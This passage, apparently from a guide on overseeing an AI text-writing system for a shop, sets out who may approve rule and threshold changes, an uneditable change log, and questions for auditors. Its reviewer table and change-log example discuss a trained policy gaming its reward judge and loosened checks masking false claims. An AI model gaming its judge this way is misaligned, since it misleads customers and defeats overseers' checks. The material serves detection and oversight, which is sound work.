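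Long tests are also harder to interpret. Sigerson and colleagues note that a contextual bandit keeps changing during the test, so the result describes a series of policies rather than the current one. The shop should record which version each customer saw. It should also keep the holdout group's fact sheet up to date, or the unoptimised text may become false.

### Who may change the rules

The shop should make it easy to tighten a rule and harder to loosen one. If anyone can block a phrase immediately, the worst result is usually some lost sales until a colleague reviews the block. Loosening a threshold can let misleading text reach customers for weeks before anyone notices.

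| Change | Who approves it | What happens first |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a phrase | Any employee | Nothing, but a colleague reviews it the next day |
| Lowering a penalty weight, or loosening a limit or threshold | The person responsible for compliance | A rerun on the fixed set of labelled texts, with new miss and false-alarm rates |
| Editing the fact sheet | The product manager and one other person | A check of the test report or invoice, and a list of the texts whose verdicts would change |
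| Editing the voice checklist | The brand editor | A comparison with editors' choices between pairs of texts |
| Adding a reward | The people responsible for compliance and marketing, together | A new calculation of the penalty weight, a test of all rewards together and a new audit |

Nobody whose pay depends on clicks should have the final say on changes to the fact sheet or any other change that affects honesty. A multiplier is a special case because software adjusts it all the time. People should control its limit and cap, and the software should log its value at every update.

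Each entry in the record should give the old and new values, the date, the reason, who proposed and approved the change, and the test results before and after. Nobody should be able to edit or delete an entry. A reviewer could then see that the flag rate fell in the same week that a looser threshold raised the judge's miss rate from 10% to 50%.

### Questions for an outside reviewer

A client, auditor or regulator may not be able to inspect the model itself, but can ask for these records:

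| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Can a false claim earn more than the best honest text? | The full reward formula, applied to real examples of both | A statement that the system penalises false claims |
| Which of the judge's errors was the policy likely to find? | Exposure figures from before training, and the repairs that followed | The judge's overall accuracy |
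| Did the policy learn to game the judge? | Scores from a held-out judge at every checkpoint, and the stopping rule | The training judge's scores on new products |
| How much false text do people see? | A hand audit with a size fixed in advance, drawn by text and by showings | The number of complaints |
| Do some readers or products get worse text? | Audit results for each group, with sample sizes | A low average across all texts |
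| Is the filter independent of training? | A record of every score that enters the reward | A filter that uses the training judge under another name |
| Are customers better off? | Returns, complaints and unsubscribes against a holdout group | Clicks or orders from a two-week test |
| Did the texts improve, or did the check get looser? | The change record, and reruns on the same labelled texts | A falling violation rate |
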